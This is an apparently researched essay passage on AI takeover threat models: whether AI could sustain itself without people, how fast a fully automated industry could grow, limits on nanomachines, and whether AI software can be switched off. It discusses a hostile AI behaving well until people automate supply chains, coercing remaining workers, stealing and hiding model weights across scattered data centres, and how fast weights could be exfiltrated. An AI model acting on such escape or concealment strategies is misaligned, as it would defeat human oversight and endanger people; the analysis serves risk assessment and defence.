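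They therefore propose to start with crude machines, comparable to those of the 1700s, and let each generation build a better one until the lunar industry can make its own chips. Earth would supply the knowledge and, in the early stages, the electronics and remotely controlled robots. In 2013 they expected that robots could build lithography machines after another couple of decades of progress in dexterity, vision and autonomy.

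An AI on Earth would have better ores than the Moon's and a complete industrial economy around it. That economy already makes all the machines it uses, which is called full closure, but it needs people to do so. Freitas and Gilbreath noted that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy, and it is still unknown. An AI that wanted to do without people would have to replace their labour and know-how.

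### Cotra against Lee

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, made self-sufficiency a milestone for forecasters. AI systems meet it if they could go on copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first they might make room for more copies by writing more efficient software, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, make chips, build power stations, and find substitutes as materials ran out. They might also have to prepare for disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra says plainly that present AI can't do this. The milestone also depends on what equipment people have installed, so an AI with all the necessary skills would still fail if human crews ran the power stations and there were too few robots to replace them.

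In the 2026 Asterisk interview, Cotra says AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within 10 years. In the January post, she also thought it might happen within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about what limits robots. Cotra thinks it is mainly their AI, as it was for self-driving cars, and that better AI would do much more with the hardware that factories already produce. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind, especially in reliability and repair costs. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable robots that are easy to repair.

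Lee's evidence comes from his reporting on simpler machines. Six years before the interview, he visited a university where the company Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from everywhere, although Lee can't think of any breakthrough that was missing. He suspects that engineering work, the human labour needed for maintenance and low profit margins together slowed their spread. Self-driving cars were also slow to spread. Ten years ago, the software of Waymo, Google's sister company, handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

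Cotra asks whether Lee would extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee accepts that production costs fall predictably once manufacturing takes off. But he doubts that buyers would want a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. For most jobs, he says, a simpler machine can do 90% of the work more cheaply if a person carries a box of parts to it.

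Lee's view has some historical support. In the 1970s Japan's industry ministry sponsored plans for a factory that would need 10 workers instead of about 750, and Freitas and Zachary reported in 1981 that the manufacturer Fanuc was about to open a plant where robots would build robots with 100 people supervising. Fanuc's robots have been building robots for decades, and the company still employs thousands of people.

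The number of robots needed is a weaker reason to expect a date as late as Lee's. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. A robot that worked around the clock would work about four times the hours of someone with a 40-hour week, so ten million robots could replace 40 million workers if they were equally fast and skilled. If humanoid output doubles every year from 50,000 in 2026, factories will have built more than ten million by the end of 2033. If output instead grows as fast as electric car production did, they will reach ten million in 2037. Lee's median of 50 years therefore depends on robots remaining worse than people at many jobs, or too expensive to maintain, long after factories can make enough of them.

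The next dispute is about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine.

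Cotra replies that AI companies might train their systems specifically for this work, because automating it would be profitable. Or the AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Clara Collier, the interviewer, adds that a shortage of trained people already hampers American efforts to build chip factories. Lee wonders how much automation would help, since a factory that replaced its workers would save their salaries but might not run much faster. He also suspects that the routine tasks are already automatic and that people are kept on to handle unfamiliar breakdowns. Cotra answers that the main benefit is the ability to build more factories, because demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC.

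TSMC's expansion offers evidence for both of them. In 2023 it postponed production at its first Arizona plant by about a year because it lacked skilled workers, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. By late 2024 the plant was reportedly producing at least as high a share of working chips as similar plants in Taiwan. The need for tacit knowledge caused a delay of about a year when experts were available to teach it. The delay with no experts alive is much harder to estimate, but an AI that had worked beside them for years would have learned some of what they knew.

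Lee also argues that the necessary work is spread all over the world. He mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawling under buildings to connect them. Robots might do 99% of a job, he says, but a person would still have to be there for the remaining 1%. If the AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, there must be a person at that mine. A related difficulty, according to Collier, is that many suppliers far up the chain have less reason to automate than a chip factory does.

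Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess with specialised programs, but AI learned to code, write essays and hold conversations at about the same time, when companies trained it on a very wide range of text. She thinks physical work could follow this pattern. On this view, nobody would have to design a separate machine for crawl spaces, because a robot that could handle new situations would learn to work there too.

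Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI civilisation would still need. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could sustain one with only thousands of human helpers. Lee doesn't, and thinks the remaining tasks might take millions or even hundreds of millions of people.

AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra suggests that a superintelligent AI could direct laboratory research leading to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Living cells show that such machines are possible. Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. He points out that engineers can build airliners but are far from building a bird that can land on a branch.

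Events since January have supported Cotra on software. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), she wrote in March that she had underestimated AI capabilities again, because some of her January predictions were already starting to come true. That makes her view of robot minds more credible, but it is little evidence about physical problems such as worn-out elbow joints or the need for mines in Chile. Lee's forecast is also less comforting than it sounds, since he thinks self-sufficient AI will probably arrive eventually.

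### Ways round the dependence

The simplest reply to AI Impacts is that the AI could wait until it could run without people. AI Impacts answers that a careful AI would first have to test whether it could run its whole supply chain, and that people would notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. In earlier replies to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee similarly argued that a large factory needs permits and a skilled workforce, and that workers who realised they were building killer robots would tell the government.

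This is a good argument against secret preparations, but an AI may not need to prepare in secret. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their own work because it will make production faster and cheaper. In that case people would build and test the self-sufficient system themselves for commercial reasons, and an AI with hostile aims would only have to behave well in the meantime. She doubts that regulation, custom or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry for more than a couple of years once the technology worked.

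Even if this reply is right, the physical limit means that AI would depend on people for some time. One critical reader of the AI Impacts post complained that it ignored obvious ways for the AI to reduce its problems, but agreed that the AI would need people for more than zero days and thought the interesting question was how long. That period could be less than ten years on Cotra's forecast, and is probably several decades on Lee's.

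The AI might also keep some people alive and working. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and did what it told them, a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. AI Impacts objects that the AI would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, a much larger and more scattered group than a few chosen accomplices. That objection is strong today, because the group numbers in the tens of millions. It would be much weaker if automation reduced the group to a few thousand people, because an AI might coerce them or they might help it willingly.

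If AI systems still need people to keep running, they can't yet kill everyone without shutting themselves down, but people might not be safe from a takeover. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while they still needed people for important physical work.

The boldest reply is that an AI that started with a small stock of chips and solar panels might not need the industrial economy, at least for some decades. Based on the figures for Colossus 2, one H100-equivalent of computing power needs about 0.85 kilowatts, or roughly 1 kilowatt with cooling. A Figure 03 robot draws about 0.46 kilowatts. A thousand of each would need nearly 1.5 megawatts. A 400-watt solar panel in a sunny place produces about 80 watts on average, so a small solar farm of about 18,000 panels would be enough. Batteries for the night would have to store about 20 megawatt-hours,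 less than 0.2% of what Tesla deployed in the third quarter of 2026.

Such a colony wouldn't be connected to the grid, so it could survive the grid's collapse. If it used a thousand H100-equivalents at a time and they lasted six years, the chips in Colossus 2 alone would be enough for thousands of years, provided they survived in storage. Its solar panels would last for decades, and the AI could collect more from rooftops and solar farms. Eventually it would have to make new chips, but it could start with simpler methods than ASML's. Laboratories already draw circuits with electron beams, which are far too slow for mass production but need much simpler equipment. This resembles the plan of Metzger and colleagues, except that the remains of human industry would replace shipments from Earth.

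The robots are the weak point of this plan. From the first day, they would have to repair one another, replace servers and rewire solar farms, because many solar installations switch off automatically when the grid fails. No humanoid robot now on sale has been shown to do all this without human help. If each of a thousand robots broke down once a week, they would need about 140 repairs a day. If the robots couldn't keep up, fewer and fewer would work until none did, and the AI would be unable to try again.

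The small stock therefore shortens the wait, but the AI would still have to wait. It would need a few thousand robots that could repair almost anything, a much lower requirement than ten million robots spread across every industry. If Cotra is right that robots mainly lack good enough minds, an AI could meet that requirement well before it was self-sufficient on today's industrial scale. Its dependence on people could then stop protecting them sooner than Lee's forecast for self-sufficiency suggests, at least if the AI were willing to gamble.

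### What to watch for

Cotra and Lee largely agree on the evidence that would change their minds. Lee would look at how many humanoids companies make, what they can do and, above all, how much they cost to buy and repair. He would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands stayed crude, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. The growth in shipments in 2026 supports Cotra's view, but few of those robots do industrial work, so it doesn't yet show that humanoids can replace workers in large numbers.

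Cotra would like to see a graph of how robot hands have improved and to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If they could, the obstacle would be cost, which usually falls with experience. If general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next couple of years, she would expect the robot route to take longer.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how to interpret specialised automation. Cotra would count any machine that took over work in chip factories or power stations as progress towards self-sufficiency. Lee expects such machines to do 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs and leave the rest to people, so he would treat rapid progress in robotics with few humanoid robots as a sign that people were still essential. Measuring how many people each site still needs would settle this. A chip factory that ran for months with nobody inside, including through breakdowns,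 would be strong evidence for Cotra's view. Lee's view would gain support if heavily automated factories still needed the same repair crews year after year.

Cotra also wants researchers to map the whole system behind AI and count how many people could die today without affecting it. Repeating the count every year would show how quickly AI's dependence on people is declining. She says the risk of a takeover depends greatly on whether the number is a million, 100,000 or 1,000.

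## How fast industry could grow if machines did the work

A factory owner who doubles the number of machines today gains little without more workers, who can't be manufactured as machines can. If machines could do all the work, robots would run factories that made more robots, power stations and factories, and output would compound until something other than labour ran short. Supporters of this argument call this an industrial explosion. If they are right, present output, such as the roughly 50,000 humanoid robots expected in 2026, is a poor guide to what industry could make ten years after full automation.

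### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the idea in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect physical work to change later and more slowly than office work, because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect and building a factory takes longer than training an AI system. They divide the change into three stages.

In the first stage, AI would direct human workers. They would wear cameras and microphones so that it could advise each of them in real time, and it would also coordinate large projects and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, and the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* adds that it could happen within a few years. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and top firms are about three times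 as productive as average ones. If AI brought everyone up to that level, and displaced office workers took manual jobs and doubled that workforce, output would rise by a factor of roughly 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to ten.

That estimate is probably too high. Making ten times as many goods takes far more steel and electricity, however well the workers are directed. Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving also finds a smaller gap between firms in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), with an American plant at the 90th percentile getting about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average plant. Only about a third of the spread between good and bad plants comes from things AI could plausibly improve, such as management and research.

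In the next stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots could then double about once a year using present physical technology. They reach this figure in two ways:

- American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to make its own value in new capital. Better management by AI could shorten that to a year or less.
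- A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, would do about $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. New factories are expensive to build in a hurry, which pushes the estimate up to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one.

Both methods use money as a proxy for physical capacity, and both need several rough adjustments. Davidson and Hadshar end their appendix with a more cautious estimate that the first doublings would take "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

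Growth could then speed up as experience made robots cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar report that in most industries, costs halve after production doubles one to five times, though a few industries take up to ten doublings. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things molecule by molecule. The number of these machines might double in days or weeks.

### A formula for growth

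The mathematics goes back to von Neumann, who also imagined the machine in a sea of spare parts. Suppose an economy makes a single good, which serves both as raw material and as machinery. Each unit of output uses up a units in inputs and wear, which leaves 1 − a. Each unit of annual output also requires a stock of machinery worth b units. If the economy reinvests everything left over, it grows at the rate

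g = (1 − a)/b.

If a = 0.5 and b = 0.7 years, half of each year's output is available for new machinery, and g is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71 a year. The doubling time is ln 2/g, or 0.97 years. Human labour doesn't appear in the formula because machines do all the work, and a and b already include the cost of those machines.

An economy that reinvests half of its surplus grows half as fast as one that reinvests all of it. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. According to Binder, they have little reason to build many more factories, because there would be nobody to work in them.

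### Binder's estimate

A real economy makes thousands of goods, and a shortage of one can hold up production of others. Binder therefore uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

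The American tables for 2017 track 402 industries. With so many industries, von Neumann's formula becomes a set of equations,

x = (A + D)x + gBx,

where x lists the output of each industry, A gives the inputs it uses up, D the equipment it has to replace and B the capital it needs. The solution is the fastest rate g at which all the industries can grow together. With one industry, it reduces to (1 − a)/b.

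Binder assumes that robots and computers replace the workers in every industry, but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. The economy then doubles about once a year. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how this doubling time changes as Binder adds costs and delays. The doubling times below come from the growth rates given there, and each row includes the assumptions in the rows above it.

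| Assumption | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labour is free | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 months | 11 months |
| Mining costs double and fossil fuels become dearer | 16 months | 12 months |
| New equipment takes 1 month to come into use, and buildings 6 | 18 months | 14 months |
| People consume roughly half of the surplus | 36 months | 26 months |

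In his later article, Binder says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That is about twice the 10 or 11 months in the top two rows, so his figure seems to leave out the delays and the more expensive materials. If all of these apply, a little over two years is a better estimate.

Delays matter less than one might expect. In the one-good economy, if new machinery takes L years to come into use, the growth rate falls to the value that satisfies

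g = ((1 − a)/b) × e^(−gL).

With the numbers used above, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from about 12 months to 15, and a two-year delay to about 24. A sceptic of fast growth who relied on delays alone would need them to be very long.

The cost of machine labour matters more. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that one server with eight AI chips can do the thinking of more than a hundred workers. The second figure depends on the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates of that differ by up to a factor of 10,000. In Binder's table, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18, though he writes that it would not affect growth significantly. He accepts that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could slow growth considerably, but he expects costs to fall quickly.

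American data doesn't seem unusually favourable. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables and assuming that machine labour was free. He set aside Ireland and Britain because of faults in their data, and the rest averaged 1.3 years, with Germany slowest at 1.8. He couldn't find reliable figures for China, which would matter most for robots.

The economy might also grow faster than these figures suggest, because today's methods suit expensive human workers. A robot-run plant needs no offices or driver's cabs. It could also return to older methods with more labour and less machinery. Binder compares a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers to a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machines, and the older mill ties up less capital per ton. He estimates that such changes would give a doubling time of four to eight months.

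The method's main weakness is that it extrapolates a long way. Leontief projected five years ahead for an economy whose structure was changing gradually. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, and the tables can't show whether today's methods would work on that scale. Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, and commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because Binder calculates what would follow from full automation without estimating when or whether it will happen.

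### The slower start

Even if AI that could do all human work arrived tomorrow, output would not double within a year, because the economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots, and the machine tools needed to build more robots are scarce. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition with 71 industries and keeps people's consumption at or above its present level.

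Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries to grow, because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. With half of output reinvested and an average construction delay of six months, electricity output takes 4.3 years to double and 2.3 more to double again. If such AI arrived in 2030, the first doubling would come in 2034 and the second in late 2036.

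The size of the initial investment has surprisingly little effect on how soon total output doubles. In a simpler version of the model, investing 13% of national output in the automated sector doubles total output in about five years, while investing only 0.1% doubles it in about twelve. This is because the sector reinvests its own output, and its growth soon outweighs the initial investment.

Binder's model passes 20 million robots around the fourth year. To match that from present numbers, robot makers would have to keep doubling about every six months, as in early 2026, for four years. Their suppliers of precision screws and gears would have to expand just as quickly. Binder cites a 2025 Epoch AI estimate that making 5 to 15 million humanoids a year was plausible by 2030, but only if demand rose extremely fast.

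These figures also cast doubt on Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold gain within a few years. In Binder's model, electricity output takes nearly five years to grow eightfold, even with plants running around the clock and no construction delays. A tenfold gain that relied on human workers would have to happen faster than that or need much less power.

### Prices and raw materials

Mueller argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* that an AI which bought up resources would drive up their prices and so limit its own expansion. Binder agrees that the prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. More people might also work in factories while the boom lasted.

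But higher prices also make it profitable to produce more. An AI buying steel would first bid up the price, and steelmakers would then build more mills, work that robots could do as readily as any other. Mueller's argument is therefore weak for goods that the machines can make, though it remains strong for those whose supply can't grow.

The remaining possible limit is raw materials. Binder puts mining at about 1% of output. If mining costs rose tenfold and nothing else changed, total costs would rise by about 9%. With plants running around the clock, a twentyfold increase in the capital needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc would cut the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year. The same increase for all mining, including oil and gas, would cut it to 0.17, a doubling time of about four years. Most of that drop comes from fossil fuels.

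A small share of costs doesn't prove that an input is unimportant, though. If production stops without it and nobody can supply more at any price, its share of costs doesn't measure its importance. Oil is close to being such an input. Binder calculates that, with current methods, building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves.

Copper would become scarce later. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5% copper. In an economy ten times as large, they would be digging ore that is about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, though the motors and cables have to be somewhat larger. Scarcity is therefore unlikely to stop the first two or three doublings, but it would force industry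 to change its methods soon afterwards.

Some of Binder's readers thought chips would be a tighter limit than minerals. He replied in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that chip factories are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that producers can make up for long delays by building more factories. But he said he had not studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry. This is a serious gap, because a table that combines all special-purpose machinery can't show how much depends on ASML's lithography machines. Older chips would be easier to produce in large numbers, but they would use more power for the same work.

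### Electricity and heat

An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would grow more slowly. Binder's estimated growth rate falls from 0.79 a year to 0.50 with nuclear power, and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. At those lower rates, the economy would double every 17 or 18 months. One reader objected that four hours is not nearly enough for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed. With enough storage for the night, growth would be even slower.

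Better technology might remove much of this limit. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a solar power system to copy itself as fast as possible. Its panels are thin plastic films that workers or robots roll out on the ground, and they last one year instead of 25. In about ten days, the whole system, including storage and 1,000 km of power lines, would generate as much energy as was used to make it. After allowing for the factories, Binder finds that energy supply could double in two or three weeks. Nobody has built such a system, and one catalyst in its batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder also thinks that robots and chips might slow the growth of the rest of the economy because their supply chains are long.

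The blog post *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) raises a more general objection. It argues that total energy consumption keeps rising because greater efficiency leads people to use more, so thermodynamic limits prevent explosive growth. These limits exist but are a long way off. The world uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts. Binder's solar power system would supply about 6,000 terawatts if it covered all the land on Earth, which is more than 300 times as much and enough for energy use to double eight times.

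At one doubling a year, industry would reach that limit in less than a decade, so growth this fast could not last long. But even after only five doublings, the economy would be 32 times its present size. The post also cites the environmental damage from rising use of materials. This is a good reason for people to limit growth, but it would not stop an AI that didn't care about the damage.

### Work that machines can't do

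Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold without more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one. This assumes they could learn it. Former drivers can't quickly become chip engineers, so a shortage of particular skills could slow growth well before output had grown twentyfold.

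The same example shows that an economy can grow rapidly without being self-sufficient. An economy in which people did 5% of the work could grow enormously and still collapse without them.

Binder's central premise is that an AI able to do every remote job could also control robots. He argues that such jobs already include animation and mechanical engineering, which require real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. A simpler reason to accept the premise is that steering a robot from a distance is itself a remote job, so an AI that could do every remote job could do that by definition.

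Binder's definition of artificial general intelligence makes the premise safe, but it leaves uncertain when AI will meet that definition. AI could become excellent at programming, law and accounting and still be clumsy with a robot arm. It would not yet be artificial general intelligence in Binder's sense, and his calculation would not yet apply. Binder says that current systems are not close, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. His argument therefore does little to help decide between Cotra's forecast for self-sufficient AI and Lee's much later one.

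Wearing out quickly matters less if robots work well until then. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would do about $5,000 of work a week. It would pay for itself in six weeks, so it would be worth buying even if it lasted only six months. Lee's doubts about maintenance are stronger if robots are also slower than people or need human mechanics, since either would reduce the return on each robot.

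### Permits, politics and demand

For his faster estimates, Binder assumes that permits take no time. In practice they could take years, and governments could also ban robot factories. He doubts a ban would last, because an automated economy could develop almost anywhere. A country that allowed one would soon be far richer than its neighbours. If production doubled every year, a two-year head start would give it four times their production. Countries that feared falling behind would therefore have a strong reason to allow it too.

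That is an argument about incentives, and governments sometimes give up profitable technologies. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to growth about ten times faster than today's and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. But it concluded that high confidence in such growth was unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate AI. Any legal limit would also depend on people remaining able to enforce it.

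Another of Binder's readers asked who would buy all the goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Demand could slow growth if people stayed in control and wanted only consumer goods. But Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A second reader replied that an arms race has no natural limit, and that factories controlled by an AI wouldn't need human customers.

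### Nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar base their last stage mostly on an analogy with living things. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. In good conditions, rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days, and both animals have brains. But Davidson and Hadshar accept that such simple creatures, which can't build things like power stations, may be too limited a model for machines that have to rebuild an economy.

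Scientists have long disagreed about whether such machines are possible. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, tiny devices that would build complex structures by holding reactive molecules in the right positions. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought they were physically impossible. Their 2003 exchange in C&EN, the American Chemical Society's magazine, recounts his two objections. The fingers needed to control each atom in a reaction would not all fit into the space (the "fat fingers" problem), and the atoms would stick to them (the "sticky fingers" problem).

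Drexler replied in an open letter published by the Foresight Institute that assemblers would not need such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, build complex molecules without them. Smalley then argued that chemistry of this kind depends on water, which would rule out many useful materials. Drexler said in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004) that he knew of no scientist willing to endorse that claim.

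Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves. But his assemblers were meant to build almost anything, and cells don't prove that a machine could do that. Researchers can move single atoms with the tip of a microscope and make moving parts out of DNA, but nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. One may still be possible, but there is no good basis for predicting when.

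If assemblers did exist, energy and heat would limit how fast they could spread. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) examined the fear that self-copying nanomachines might consume the living world. He assumed they would need about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they converted. Early designs could need far more energy. Freitas and Merkle calculated that one simple assembler would use 3,800 to 15,000 megajoules per kilogram to copy itself.

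Even at 100 megajoules per kilogram, making a trillion tonnes of nanomachines, roughly the dry mass of all life on Earth, would take 10²³ joules. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, puts the sunlight reaching the Earth at 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. If the machines gave off heat at 1% of that rate, which would disturb the climate about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, the job would take nearly two years. They could work faster only by giving off more heat, which would make them easier to detect. *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* applies similar reasoning to taking apart the planet Mercury and concludes that the work would look more like a gigantic logistics project than a spreading goo.

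These limits rule out nanomachines that consume the planet overnight, but not a smaller quantity doing a more specific task. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, a thousand tonnes of nanomachines would need about 28 gigawatt-hours, which the computing hardware at Colossus 2 can draw in less than a day.

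## Whether AI software can be switched off

In the third Terminator film, Skynet has no central computer for John Connor to destroy. It is software that runs on ordinary computers in homes and offices all over the world. Being spread across so many machines would protect it far better than armour. This is also relevant to the fifth claim, that people could cut the power, delete the program or reprogram it before the harm became irreversible.

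### What a running model needs

When an AI model isn't running, it is a file of weights, or parameters. To run, it needs chips with enough fast memory to hold the file, along with electricity and cooling. It also needs a network connection to affect anything outside the building, though it can keep running without one. The model stops as soon as its chips lose power, but the file stays on disk, so someone can start it again later.

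Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, shows how much hardware this takes. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes (TB). The same figure appears in the report by 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, along with 5.6 TB for a version that stores each parameter in 16 bits. Real files are slightly larger than the formula suggests. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, measured 1.56 TB for Kimi K3, the previous model, which has the same number of parameters.

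According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model uses only 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total, to produce each piece of text. But it uses different parameters for different pieces, so all the parameters have to be in fast memory. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model, lists how many chips of each type this takes. The memory and power figures are Nvidia's maximum ratings for complete servers.

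| Nvidia chip | Chips needed | Total memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 32 | 2.6 TB | 41 kW |
| H200 | 16 | 2.3 TB | 20 kW |
| B200 | 16 | 2.9 TB | 29 kW |
| B300 | 8 | 2.3 TB | 14.5 kW |

Eight B300 chips fit in one server, which weighs 168 kg according to NVIDIA. That is more than five times what an Atlas robot can carry for long, and the server would drain a Figure 03's battery in under ten minutes. A humanoid controlled by a model this large would therefore need a radio link to a server elsewhere. People could cut the robot off from the model by jamming the link or shutting down the server, though a smaller model on board might keep it running.

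A model of this size couldn't hide where Skynet did either. The best gaming graphics cards have 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 49 of them. Someone could in principle split the model across many home computers, but the parts would have to exchange data constantly. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that network speed can slow the model down even when its parts run on servers in a data centre, where connections are hundreds of times faster than in most homes.

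This is an engineering limit, and it is already easing. One copy needs about a third as much power on B300s as on H100s, and smaller models need even less. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* says that another model in use in 2026 needs about 640 gigabytes of memory, and four B300s can run it. Since small models keep catching up with older large ones, a dangerous model might one day run on a home computer, but the leading models of 2026 need equipment that few people own.

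### One data centre and many copies

A single data centre is easy to shut down. Its operator can stop the software, and the electricity company can cut the supply, although somebody also has to turn off the backup generators. Epoch AI finds the largest sites in satellite images, so an AI could hardly hide one. A program confined to one data centre could keep the power on only by persuading or deceiving the people who control the switches.

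A model is harder to shut down when copies of it run in many places. Vox points out that Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. Shutdown is still manageable as long as one company controls all the copies and can stop them together.

Moonshot AI no longer controls every copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In November 2026 it released the weights for anyone to download and run, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). If researchers found a dangerous fault in the model, the company could correct its own version but not the copies other people had downloaded. Mueller says computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does something wrong, but to do that here they would have to reach every copy. Each copy still has an owner who can switch it off, so the release doesn't make the model a rogue AI, but it does mean that nobody has a complete list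 of the copies.

Weights can also be copied quickly. A 1.56 TB file takes about 21 minutes to cross a connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary for a data centre. The file's size can also help defenders. If a company limited data leaving its servers to 10 megabits a second, the same file would take about two weeks to get out, giving the company that long to notice. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen the protection of model weights.

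A stolen copy of an AI model needs hardware to run on. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 of its own H100s, which together rent for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. A company could easily afford that, but someone has to pay, and the firm that owns the chips has a record of the customer.

The need for hardware would also make a rogue AI harder to hide as it grew, unless it could spread across many sites belonging to other people. Ten copies on B300 servers would draw 145 kW, about as much as 120 American homes, and could run unnoticed in a rented corner of a data centre. Ten thousand copies would draw 145 MW, as much as a large data centre, and at one site that much equipment and its electricity bill would be difficult to hide. The chips sold as of 2025 need about 30 GW, enough for as many as two million such servers, so a few copies scattered among them would be very hard to find.

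Governments could make AI software easier to switch off by tracking high-end chips, much as they track nuclear weapons material. They could monitor shipments and inventories, and require chips to transmit their location. These measures would help most with the largest models, which need the most conspicuous equipment.

### Three last resorts

People have proposed ways to stop a hostile AI that has already spread around the world, but Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Vox that they "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without working through them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect.

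He starts from an extreme case, in which the AI has spread across the world or soon will, poses an imminent and catastrophic threat, and can survive without human maintainers, which no present AI can do. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres or isolating parts of a network, although he thinks they would probably be critical to any overall strategy. The paper is therefore about the options that remain if people wait too long, and it doesn't show that they could not switch off today's AI.

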